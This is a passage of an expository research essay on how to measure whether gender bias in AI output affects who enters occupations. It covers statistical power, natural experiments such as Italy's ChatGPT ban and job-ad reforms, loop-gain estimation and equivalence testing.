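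To support a claim of no important effect, a researcher must decide in advance how large a change would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 1 point and the true change were zero, the researcher would need about 59,000 respondents in each period to have an 80% chance of showing this. The ACS would not provide that many registered nurses, but a study that pooled related occupations could have enough respondents.

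Ruling out feedback is harder than ruling out an effect, because the feedback is only part of the total change. In the earlier loop-gain example, the initial fall is 2 points. Even if a researcher knew that figure exactly, detecting the further fall would take about 11,000 respondents in each period for a gain of 0.5 and about 4 million for a gain of 0.05. The ACS could therefore provide evidence against a strong loop in an occupation with more than about 1.1 million workers, but neither the ACS nor the CPS could distinguish a weak loop from none.

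## Natural experiments that could isolate the effect

National surveys are too small to show the effect of biased output on most occupations, and other causes change women's share at the same time. A natural experiment can help with both problems. If researchers know when exposure changed, and for whom, they can look for a break in women's share at that date and collect detailed records from the employers or schools involved. No event so far is good enough for measuring the effect on occupational composition, but economists have used similar events to study family size, teenage births and segregation at work.

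### What a usable event needs

A useful event would meet five conditions:

1. **Uneven exposure.** Some employers, schools or places gain or lose access while similar ones don't. ChatGPT's release is a poor natural experiment because it reached most countries at once.
2. **Unrelated timing.** Nobody chose the date because of a trend in the occupation. If a university bought chatbot licenses because women were leaving its computing courses, a later fall in women's share could be the old trend continuing.
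3. **Enough duration.** The change lasts long enough for the outcome to respond, which means weeks for a shortlist and years for a profession.
4. **A measured change in biased output.** Researchers know how much the event altered the rankings, advice or pictures that people saw. Otherwise, a null result could mean either that biased output has no effect or that people saw about as much of it as before.
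5. **Little spillover.** The event leaves the comparison group alone. If applicants who lose out at one employer move to another, both employers' figures change.

These conditions tend to conflict. An abrupt ban has clear timing but seldom lasts, while a law lasts longer but gives employers time to prepare.

### How earlier trends can spoil a comparison

Suppose a regulator suspends a resume-ranking tool in the north of a country and leaves it running in the south. Women's share of newly hired technicians then rises from 30% to 33% in the north and from 28% to 29% in the south. The difference-in-differences estimate of the suspension's effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points.

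The credibility of this result depends on what happened before the suspension. The table shows two possible histories with the same figures for years 2 and 3.

| History | Region | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 (tool suspended in the north) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | North | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| Parallel | South | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| Diverging | North | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Diverging | South | 27% | 28% | 29% |

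In the parallel history, both regions gained 1 point in year 2, and the north pulled ahead only after the suspension. In the diverging history, the north had already gained 2 points more than the south in year 2, perhaps because a new technical college was recruiting women. If that trend continued, the suspension had no effect.

The researcher could subtract the earlier 2-point difference from the later one, which leaves an estimated effect of zero. This works only if the trend would have continued at the same pace. If the college had filled its places by year 2, the true effect would be closer to 2 points.

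Checking earlier trends also takes a lot of data. With 2,000 hires per region each year, the 95% confidence interval for the earlier difference would run from about −2 to +6 points. The researcher could find no significant difference in prior trends and still have missed one large enough to explain the whole result. Detecting a 2-point difference reliably would take about 16,000 hires per region each year.

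Kahn-Lang and Lang, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, argue that researchers should explain why the groups started at different levels and why the cause of that difference would not also affect their trends. They also want researchers to justify the scale on which they expect the trends to be parallel. Suppose women's share rises from 40% to 44% in an exposed occupation and from 10% to 12% in a comparison occupation. The estimated effect is positive in percentage points, because the exposed occupation gained 4 and the comparison gained 2, but negative in proportional terms, because the exposed occupation's share grew by 10% and the comparison's by 20%.

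### Brazilian soap operas and family size

The closest precedent for a slow cultural effect comes from Brazilian television. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) studied the spread of Globo, the network that dominated production of Brazilian soap operas, or novelas. Families in novelas were much smaller than real ones. In 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or below had no children and 21% had one. At 1970 birth rates, the average Brazilian woman would have had 5.8 children.

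Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so La Ferrara and colleagues could compare areas that had it with areas that did not yet have it. They used census data from 1970 to 1991 for 3,659 areas. In a separate analysis of individual women, living in an area with the signal lowered the probability of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average. This is about as large as the drop associated with two more years of education. The effect was not significant at ages 15 to 24, but the probability fell by 8% at ages 25 to 34 and by 11% at ages 35 to 44.

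The case for a causal effect depends on why some areas got the signal first. Governments handed out broadcasting licenses largely as political favors, which makes it less likely that Globo followed falling birth rates. Consistent with this, after La Ferrara and colleagues accounted for fixed differences between areas, Globo's coverage was unrelated to earlier levels of fertility or changes in it. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, using Globo's future arrival and women outside childbearing age, and found no effect in either.

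A television signal brings news, advertising and a new way to spend the evening as well as novelas. La Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the novelas from television in general, but they offer some suggestive evidence that the novelas mattered. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after the main characters in that year's novelas. The arrival of SBT, a second network that imported programs from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on fertility, and viewers generally didn't see those programs as realistic portraits of Brazil. Comparing networks is the right approach because it varies the content as well as access to television, though the comparison is less convincing if much of SBT's audience could already watch Globo.

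Biased AI output could likewise have a small effect each year that adds up over decades. But researchers couldn't use a map of transmitters to identify who was exposed, as they could with Globo, because a generated picture can reach anyone with an internet connection.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about teenage mothers, across the United States in 2009, so no area without the program could serve as a comparison. Kearney and Levine (2015) instead compared television markets where MTV had been more and less popular before the show began. They found that the show led to a 4.3% reduction in teenage births (restated in Kearney and Levine 2016).

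Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner reproduced every result in the study but rejected its conclusion, arguing that births in the two kinds of market were not on parallel trends before the show began. Kearney and Levine disputed this in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, and after several rounds of exchange the challenge appeared in a journal as *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, 2020). Both sides had the same data and estimates, so checking the calculations could not settle the disagreement.

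The Brazilian and American studies differ mainly in why exposure varied. It depended on who got a broadcasting license in Brazil, but on what people already liked to watch in the United States, so places where MTV was popular may also have differed in other ways that affected teenage births.

Jaeger and colleagues warn that this problem is common when a change happens everywhere at once and researchers use an earlier characteristic as a proxy for exposure. Studies of ChatGPT's release face the same risk. A researcher might rank counties by their share of technology workers in 2021 and assume that the highest-ranked counties were exposed to the most AI output. But women's share of many occupations could already have been changing faster in those counties, for reasons that also made them centers of technology.

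### Removing gender preferences from job ads

Studies of job ads are the most direct precedent, because the event they examine changed a gendered message and left most of the recruitment process alone. Card, Colella and Lalive (2023), in *Gender Preferences in Job Vacancies and Workplace Gender Diversity*, studied Austria's largest job board, where employers could state whether they wanted a man or a woman. Austria had outlawed the practice in 1985 and extended fines to all private employers in 2004, with no visible effect. In early 2005, more than 40% of vacancies still stated a preference. That spring, a government equality office began telling employers and newspapers about the law, and by mid-2006 the share had dropped below 5%.

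Card and colleagues linked vacancies from 2000 to 2010 to social security records of the people hired. Few employers stated a preference after the campaign, so the researchers used each firm's earlier ads for the same occupation to predict which vacancies would have stated one. Relative to vacancies with no predicted preference, women's share of hires rose by 2.3 percentage points where the predicted preference was for men, and men's share rose by 3.7 points where it was for women. Some predictions were wrong, which diluted the estimates, so the effect on vacancies that would have stated a preference was roughly twice as large.

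On March 1, 2019, a job board in Xiamen, China, removed the gender field from all its ads without warning employers. This allowed Kuhn and Shen (2021), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, to follow the same ads before and after the change. Women's share of callbacks for jobs that had asked for men rose by 3.0 percentage points, from a little under 5%. Men's share for jobs that had asked for women rose by 9.9 percentage points, from about 7%. The changes appeared within a week and lasted at least the six months the study covered. In the published version, Kuhn and Shen put the relative increases at 61% for women and 146% for men.

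The Chinese event was more abrupt than the Austrian change, which took about a year, but the Chinese data end at callbacks. The Austrian data let Card and colleagues see who got the job and how the firms' workforces changed afterwards. Kuhn and Shen also looked for spillover to ads that had never stated a preference and detected none.

Both results suggest that a gendered message can keep people out of jobs that employers would have given them. Before the Austrian campaign, women filled only 3% of vacancies that asked for men, and removing that request changed women's share of those hires by perhaps 5 points. A chatbot's slightly masculine wording is a much weaker message than an explicit request, so it would probably have a smaller effect per ad. In China, the change had little effect for drivers, electricians and nurses, possibly because few people of the other sex had the training. A short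 study of AI output might find no effect in such occupations for the same reason.

### Candidate events involving AI

The table lists events that researchers might use in a similar way. The dates show when useful data could first exist, often well before anyone publishes them.

| Event | Groups to compare | Outcome | Earliest readable date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | Italy and neighboring countries | Job ads, applications, shortlists | April 2023 | Lasted four weeks |
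| Country access limits | Countries with and without access | Course choices, new hires | About a year after access changes | The countries differ in many other ways |
| California State University's license | Its students and those at similar universities | Changes of major, later first jobs | 2026 for majors, 2029 for most first jobs | Other students can use free chatbots |
| Estonia's school program | Students in the program and those a year or two older | University applications | Summer 2027 | Each year's students also meet newer models |
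| Phased rollout of hiring software | Offices that get it early and late | Shortlists and hires | Within a year of the first office | The employer chooses the order |
| New York City's audit law | Jobs inside and outside the city | Hires at employers with automated tools | 2024 | Weak compliance |
| Illinois's AI hiring law | Employers on either side of the state border | Applicants and hires | Early 2027, for a full year | Notice may not change the tool |
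| EU rules for high-risk AI | Employers inside and outside the EU | Hires | 2028 | Developers may change their products everywhere |

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority moved to block ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. The timing was unrelated to who does which job, and other European countries kept their access. This makes the suspension the cleanest natural experiment on AI access so far, and economists have used it to study several outcomes other than occupational bias.

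Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They used only the four workdays before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it began, partly to avoid Easter. Overall output did not change significantly. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of users active each day was -0.9 to +2.1 percentage points, compared with an average share of 23%. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two workdays without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been giving them faulty code.

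In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing access lowered productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%, and less experienced programmers lost the most productivity. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

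Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture the cycle of designing, writing and testing software. Their objection is reasonable, but a longer window includes more unrelated events, such as April 25, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Kreitmeir and Raschky, the first researchers to study the ban, changed their interpretation of it. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a brief drop in software releases and emphasized the harm to productivity.

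Investors respond faster than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of Italian firms with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. Share prices can move within days because they reflect expectations about the future, whereas occupational composition changes only as people change jobs.

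A four-week ban is far too short to measurably change women's share of an occupation. Suppose biased chatbots lowered women's share of hires by 0.47 points, as in the earlier screening example, and the ban removed the whole effect. An occupation that replaces 10% of its workers each year would replace about 0.8% of them in four weeks, so women's share of the occupation would rise by less than 0.004 points.

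The ban was also incomplete. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, as did use of the anonymous browsing network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant the ban did not cover.

The best remaining use of the Italian ban would be to study something that changes immediately, such as the wording of job ads. Researchers could compare archived Italian ads from April 2023 with ads from the weeks on either side and from other countries. But ChatGPT had been out for only four months, and a later estimate attributed about 3% of the text in LinkedIn job postings to AI. Most ads would probably have read the same without the ban.

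### Access limits and education licenses

Longer restrictions exist elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper lists China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries where ChatGPT was not accessible. These restrictions last long enough to study, but comparing countries is difficult. Women's share of engineers in Iran and Italy could diverge because of law, education or economic crisis, and people in some of these countries have local chatbots. China's technology companies, for example, offer AI agents for university applications. A permanent restriction also provides no before-and-after contrast in exposure, so the most useful date would be the day a country opened or closed access. The comparison group would be neighbors that had followed the same trend before that day.

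Licenses for universities and schools are more promising because they reach people who are choosing an occupation. In 2025 California State University began giving its students ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities. Researchers could compare changes of major there with those at public universities that did not buy a license. Students who entered in autumn 2025 would finish four-year degrees in 2029, so there will be little data on their first jobs before then.

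Students at universities without a license can still use a free chatbot. Suppose the license raises the share of students who ask a chatbot about careers from 35% to 45%. If the chatbot's advice would lower women's share of engineering students by 2 percentage points when everyone used it, the license would lower that share by only 0.2 points. A university might also have bought licenses as part of a wider plan to expand technical courses, which could itself change who enrolls.

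Estonia began a national program in the 2025–26 school year to give AI tools to students in the first two years of upper secondary school. The older of these students should apply to university in 2027. Students who finished school just before the program reached them form a natural comparison group, but they chose their university courses when AI models were older and the job market was different. Latvian and Lithuanian students could show how choices changed without the program. If Estonia had chosen some schools by lottery to get the tools a year or two before the others, researchers could have compared schools within the same year.

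Giving schools a chatbot license in stages helps isolate the chatbot's effect only if something unrelated to students' plans decides the order. Schools that volunteer first may have more enthusiastic computing teachers, who could attract girls to the subject even without the chatbot.

### Phased rollouts inside large employers

Large employers often introduce software office by office, which may be the best opportunity to study hiring. The offices share a personnel system, the outcome appears within months, and the employer has records of when each office started using the tool. An outside researcher would need the employer's cooperation to get any of this data.

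The order of the rollout matters again, because head office might start with the branches that have the most vacancies, which may also be the ones that women are leaving. A lottery would remove this problem by making the rollout a randomized trial, like the recruitment experiments described earlier. If a lottery isn't possible, an order based on something administrative, such as the date each office's old software contract expires, would be easier to defend than one based on need.

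Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from even a well-ordered rollout if they choose the wrong comparison. Suppose a biased ranker lowers women's share of hires by 1 percentage point in the first year an office uses it and by 3 points in the second, as recruiters come to rely on it.

| Offices | Effect in year 1 | Effect in year 2 | Change between years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in year 1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
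| Started in year 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Not started | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the early offices as the comparison group for the offices that started in year 2 would give an estimate of −1 − (−2) = +1 point. The ranker would appear to help women, although it harmed them in every office that used it. Comparing the year 2 starters with offices that had not started gives the correct −1. Bonabi and colleagues make a related argument for studying sudden bans, which is that people who adopt a technology at different times have felt its effects for different lengths of time.

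Spillover may be smaller within one employer than across a labor market, but it doesn't disappear. An applicant whom the ranker rejects in one office may apply to another branch nearby. Grouping neighboring offices and switching each group together would reduce the problem but would leave fewer independent groups to compare.

### Hiring laws in New York City, Illinois and the EU

New York City began enforcing its audit requirement for automated hiring tools in July 2023, so researchers could already compare hires made before and after that date. The Austrian fines of 2004 show why relying on the date is risky, since a law changes exposure only if employers respond to it. The New York State Comptroller has called the city's enforcement ineffective.

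Suppose a ranker lowers women's share of hires by 1.9 points at employers that use it, and the law reduces the share of hires made with it from 40% to 35%. Women's share of all hires in the city would rise by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points. As with mislabeled firms, detecting an effect this diluted takes a larger sample, here about 400 times as many hires as a direct comparison of users with non-users. If the law also led employers to replace a biased tool with a fairer one, dividing the 0.1 points by the change in use would not recover the original tool's effect.

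Illinois has required employers to tell people about AI use in hiring since January 2026. Researchers could compare employers on either side of the state border, since they recruit from some of the same towns. But learning that AI will assess them may discourage some people from applying and make others more willing to apply, as Avery and colleagues found among women in their experiment. A change in who gets hired could then come from the notice rather than the ranking, and researchers would need applicant data to tell the two apart. Many employers with offices in several states will also probably use one procedure everywhere, which would weaken the comparison.

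The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, which imposes duties on data quality, testing and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others. The earlier date applies to recruitment software, so the first full year of data under these duties would be 2028.

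The delay makes the event harder to use because some developers had probably started changing their products to meet the original deadline, so the months before December 2027 will not show an unregulated market. The duties also apply across the EU at once, so the comparison group has to be employers outside it, in countries such as Britain and Switzerland. If developers sell those employers the same revised software, both groups will change together and the estimate will understate the effect of the rules.

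### Separating stereotypes from everything else AI does

People who lose access to a chatbot lose its help with coding, applications and homework as well as its stereotypes. Studies of access shocks can therefore measure only AI's combined effects. If women's share of programming jobs changed after a ban, researchers could not say whether the cause was reduced exposure to biased advice, less automation or the loss of a tool that men and women had used differently.

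To isolate the stereotypes, researchers need events that change how biased the output is, as well as how many people see it. Write the total effect of access as

effect = A + s × b,

where b is the bias of the output relative to the content it replaces, s is the fraction of that bias that passes into people's decisions, and A is everything else that access does. One access shock gives one equation with two unknowns, even if an audit has measured b.

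Suppose two university systems license different assistants and a similar third system licenses none. An audit measures how far each assistant's engineering suggestions skew toward men or women, compared with the advice students would otherwise have received.

| Assistant | Bias (b), in points | Change in women's share of engineering students, relative to no license |
|---|---|---|
| X | −4 | −1.5 points |
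| Y | +1 | −0.5 points |

The assistants differ by 5 points in bias and 1 point in effect, so s is 0.2 and A is −0.7. An unbiased assistant would still have lowered women's share by 0.7 points, perhaps because it made the likely automation of engineering work more visible. A researcher who had studied only assistant X would have blamed stereotypes for the whole 1.5-point fall, though they caused only 0.8 points of it. With only assistant Y, the researcher might have concluded that suggesting engineering to more women had backfired.

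The calculation assumes that A is the same for both assistants. If X were also better at mathematics, students might use it differently, and the two effects would be harder to separate. A third assistant with a different bias would partly test this assumption, because its result should fall on the same line if A is the same for all three.

The Brazilian comparison of Globo with SBT was also useful because the two networks' content differed. The job-ad studies came closer to isolating the effect, since the gender requests disappeared while the job board kept operating. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model update that changes bias but little else.

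A single access shock can also provide some variation in bias if the model's output leans toward men in some occupations and toward women in others. As in the earlier comparison of truck drivers and maids, women's share of applicants should change in opposite directions, rising in the first group and falling in the second after a long suspension. This approach needs outputs saved before the suspension, in the language people used. An audit of today's ChatGPT in English would be weak evidence of the advice an Italian student received in March 2023.

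A large employer could phase in two rankers, one in half its offices and the other in the rest. A lottery would decide which ranker each office gets and when. Before the rollout, the employer would run both rankers on the same past applications to measure how differently each ranks women and men in each occupation. Comparing offices that have a ranker with those still waiting would show the effect of using one at all. Comparing hires between the two groups of offices would show how much of the rankers' bias carries over into who gets hired.

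## Combining the evidence on each link into a test of the whole loop

One trip round the loop could take decades, so researchers may never follow a single change from hiring to training data to a new model and back to hiring. But they can estimate each link separately and multiply the estimates to get the loop gain, the fraction of an initial change that returns after one trip. This could show that a loop is too weak to matter long before anyone could see its effects in labor statistics.

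### From four links to one gain

Consider only the part of the loop that runs through beliefs about who does a job. Suppose model output moves by 0.8 percentage points for each point of change in the workforce, people's beliefs move by 0.1 points for each point of change in output, and entrants' choices move by 0.2 points for each point of change in belief. If a quarter of entrants see the output, the gain is

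0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.004.

An initial 2-point fall in women's share would grow by about 0.4%, to 2.008 points. That increase would occur only after new workers had replaced the old ones and new text had replaced the old in training corpora.

These values are invented, and the real ones could be very different. The table varies one value at a time over a plausible range and leaves the other three unchanged.

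| Link | Starting value | Range | Gain at the bottom | Gain at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, per point of workforce change | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Beliefs, per point of output | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.028 |
| Entrants' choices, per point of belief | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Share of entrants who see the output | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.0016 | 0.014 |

The ranges are rough judgments based on some evidence. Output could respond by more than a point if models exaggerate stereotypes. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, found slight exaggeration when they compared Google's pictures for 45 occupations with US labor statistics. The University of Washington (2015) reported that manipulated search results in their experiment on beliefs accounted for about 7% of people's later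 estimates, which suggests a belief value near 0.07. The value of 0.7 comes from Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment, where pages that differed by 40 points in their share of men produced a 27-point difference in beliefs.

The choice link could be zero, meaning that the perceived gender mix of a job doesn't affect who applies. *Breaking Gender Barriers* (2021) describes a field experiment in Britain's national recruitment program for social workers, in which changing the perceived share of men did not affect men's applications. Women considering a male-dominated job may respond differently.

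Beliefs are the largest source of uncertainty in the table, mainly because their maximum of 0.7 comes from unfamiliar jobs such as peruker. If 0.15 is a more realistic maximum for well-known occupations, the share of entrants who see the output becomes the main uncertainty. Raising any one of the four values to the top of its range doesn't bring the gain above 0.03. Raising all four would bring it to about 0.38, and the initial 2-point fall would grow to 3.2 points. With 0.15 as the maximum for beliefs, the largest gain would be 0.08.

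### When multiplication gives the wrong answer

The calculation combines averages from different groups of people. Kay and colleagues recruited online workers in the United States, who may respond to pictures differently from students choosing a course. Even averages from a single group can mislead if the people whose beliefs change are not the people whose choices depend on those beliefs. The table applies the numbers from an example in Imai (2022), *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, to women who see pictures that portray an occupation as male.

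| Share of women | What the pictures do to the belief that it is a man's job | What that belief does | Effect of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Create it | Makes them apply | They apply |
| 30% | Nothing; they never hold it | Would put them off | None |
| 10% | Remove it | Makes them apply | They don't apply |
| 30% | Nothing; they always hold it | Puts them off | None |

On average, the pictures make the belief 20 percentage points more common, and the belief lowers applications by 20 points. Multiplying the two averages predicts that the pictures will lower applications by 4 points, but they raise applications by 20 points because most of the women whose beliefs change like the idea of entering a man's field.

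That example is extreme, but milder versions are easy to imagine. If *a* is the effect of output on a person's beliefs and *b* is the effect of those beliefs on the person's choice, then

average of *a* × *b* = (average *a* × average *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

Suppose half of students have an *a* of 0.2 and a *b* of 0.4, and the other half don't respond. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.2, but the average product is 0.04 instead of 0.02. The gain is therefore 0.008, twice the original estimate.

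It helps to study both links in the same population. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposes a parallel design, in which researchers split a sample at random, then randomize only the pictures in one half and both the pictures and the belief in the other. The combined results identify the effect that passes through beliefs if changing the belief directly has no side effects and the belief affects each person's choice equally whichever pictures that person saw. Without the second condition, the design gives only a range of possible effects, although the range can sometimes show the direction. Because researchers can't simply assign beliefs, a related design only encourages people toward a belief, for example by showing them official figures. Its results apply to the people who respond to the encouragement.

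The gain can also depend on the size of the change. Vlasceanu and Amodio compared pages that differed by 40 points, but in the loop a 1-point change in the workforce changes output by only 0.8 points, or fewer than one picture in a hundred. If people respond only to differences they notice, the gain could be zero for small changes and substantial for large ones.

Several routes may operate at once, and their gains then add. Suppose the rankings from AI screening tools also move by 0.8 points per point of workforce change, hires move by 0.4 points per point of change in the rankings, and employers make a tenth of their hires with such tools. This route has a gain of 0.032 (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1), eight times that of the route through beliefs. Leaving out a route can therefore cause a larger error than mismeasuring one of its links. Researchers could also count a route twice. If they measure how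 output responds by comparing successive commercial models, their estimate already includes any effect of AI-written text in the corpora, so adding a separate gain for that text would count it again.

Imai and colleagues assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, but students talk to their friends. If every exposed student passed half of the effect to one unexposed classmate, the gain would rise from 0.004 to 0.006. Competition for places could reduce the gain, since another woman may take the place that an exposed student turns down.

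### Testing whether the gain is negligible

As with changes in women's share, a nonsignificant estimate doesn't show that the gain is negligible. Showing that requires an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin, the largest gain that would be negligible, and starts from the assumption that the true gain lies outside it. The researcher rejects that assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin.

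At the usual 5% level, the relevant interval is the 90% one, as Fitzgerald (2024) explains in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*. The method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, and the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside both ends. Suppose the margin is 0.05 in either direction, so that a loop at the upper limit would turn a 2-point change into about 2.1 points. Four studies might find the following:

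| Study | Estimated gain | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | −0.010 to 0.018 | No | Any gain is negligible |
| B | 0.004 | −0.150 to 0.158 | No | Inconclusive |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010 to 0.030 | Yes | A loop exists, but its gain is negligible |
| D | 0.150 | 0.080 to 0.220 | Yes | The gain is large enough to matter |

A conventional test gives the same result for A and B, although only A is evidence against a loop that matters. Researchers often confuse the two. Fitzgerald reanalyzed the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals and found that 36% to 63% of the estimates failed equivalence tests with generous margins. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied the same method to replications in cancer biology, and 11 studies provided no evidence for or against an effect.

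The result depends on the margin, so the researcher should justify the margin before seeing the data, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) recommends. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a very small margin leaves the test with little power, while a very large one makes the conclusion meaningless. Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts or the people affected for the smallest effect they would consider important. For occupational bias, these could include workers and employers as well as economists.

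Showing that a loop exists requires evidence for every link. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) uses the larger of two links' p-values as the p-value for the chain. If one link has a p-value of 0.001 and the other 0.30, the chain's p-value is 0.30.

Showing that a route is negligible can take much less evidence, because one very weak link may be enough. If researchers could show that entrants' choices move by at most 0.05 points per point of belief, the gain through beliefs could not exceed 0.042, even if everyone were exposed and the output and belief values were at the top of their ranges.

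If no link is that weak, researchers can multiply the upper limits. With four links, each limit needs 98.75% confidence for the product to have at least 95%, since the four 1.25% chances of error could add up to 5%. Limits of 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 would give a maximum gain of 0.04, just inside the margin. Multiplying limits is far more practical than detecting a gain of 0.05 directly in labor statistics, which would take about 4 million respondents in each period. But it covers only the routes that researchers measured, and the problems with multiplication still apply.

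### What different results would establish

Most patterns of results would answer only part of the question. In the table, "doesn't change" means an equivalence test found that any change was negligible. As before, the long route to the training data runs through the workforce and the short route bypasses it.

| Result | What it would establish | What it would rule out or leave open |
|---|---|---|
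| Output changes beliefs or shortlists, but the workforce doesn't change | Biased output influences people | Rules out a sizable workforce effect in the period studied, but not a later one through education |
| The workforce changes, but new text and pictures don't | AI output affects who does the job | Rules out a sizable long route through the material examined |
| The workforce and the corpora change, but later models' output doesn't | The change reaches the training data | Rules out sizable feedback through those models, though others may respond |
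| AI-written text makes later models more skewed, but the workforce doesn't change | The short route exists | Rules out a sizable labor-market loop so far, but more skewed models could affect hiring later |
| Every link responds, and the gain is inside the margin | A closed loop exists | Rules out a gain large enough to matter |
| Every link responds, and the gain is above the margin | A closed loop is large enough to matter | Leaves open the gain in other occupations and with later models |
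| No link shows a significant effect, and the intervals are wide | Nothing | Leaves open a strong loop, a weak one or none |

A closed loop is not necessarily the most harmful of these results. If biased screening lowered women's share of an occupation by 2 percentage points, a loop with a gain of 0.004 would lower it by only another 0.008 points. The initial drop would matter far more, even if it never showed up in a corpus.

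### Whether to act before there is proof

Developers and regulators will have to make decisions before most of this evidence exists. The best argument for acting early is that a loop may be hard to see until it has done harm. Fybish and Susnjak cite work by Khritankov, who argues that the effects of a feedback loop may become observable only after a model has been in use for some time. Wyllie and colleagues, who found that small groups could disappear from generated faces, propose deliberately using the loop to correct bias. Their method, called algorithmic reparation, samples training data so that marginalized groups are better represented. If people's decisions then follow the model's output, the loop would help to remove a skew that it could otherwise have entrenched.

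The best argument for restraint is Khosrowi's warning that welcoming models' influence on the world may let values shape them in ways that make them less credible. Someone who asks for a picture of a typical engineering team may want to know what such teams look like now, which a more balanced picture wouldn't show. Fybish and Susnjak add that algorithmic reparation may reduce accuracy and, over time, increase the effect of mislabeled data. Khosrowi doesn't favor simply counteracting models' influence either, because that could sacrifice its benefits.

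Kay and colleagues take no position on whether designers should intervene, but they think designers should know about the inequalities in their systems. Their participants rated search results more highly when the pictures matched the stereotype, so users might like a company's results less if it balanced them.

Part of the disagreement is about which mistake would be worse. Fitzgerald notes that the usual 5% significance level and 80% power imply that a false alarm is four times as serious as a missed effect. A regulator need not accept that ratio. Suppose a correction costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the loop is strong, but none otherwise. The correction would be worth making if the chance of a strong loop were above 5%, which is far short of what a journal would accept as proof.

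For many corrections, the loop's gain hardly matters. A screening tool that marks down qualified women harms them even if the gain is zero, so an employer has reason to fix it now. The gain matters much more when the only reason to change accurate output is to influence the future workforce, and a gain of 0.004 would be too small to justify that.

Correcting every model at once would also remove the comparison group researchers need to tell whether the correction worked. Fybish and Susnjak describe hold-out sets, groups of people whom researchers deliberately keep outside a model's influence. Keeping such a group would be hard to defend if it meant leaving some applicants with a hiring tool known to be biased. It would be easier to justify for generated pictures. A developer could give a new setting to a random half of its users for a few months, then compare the two halves on the pictures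 they publish and what their readers believe.
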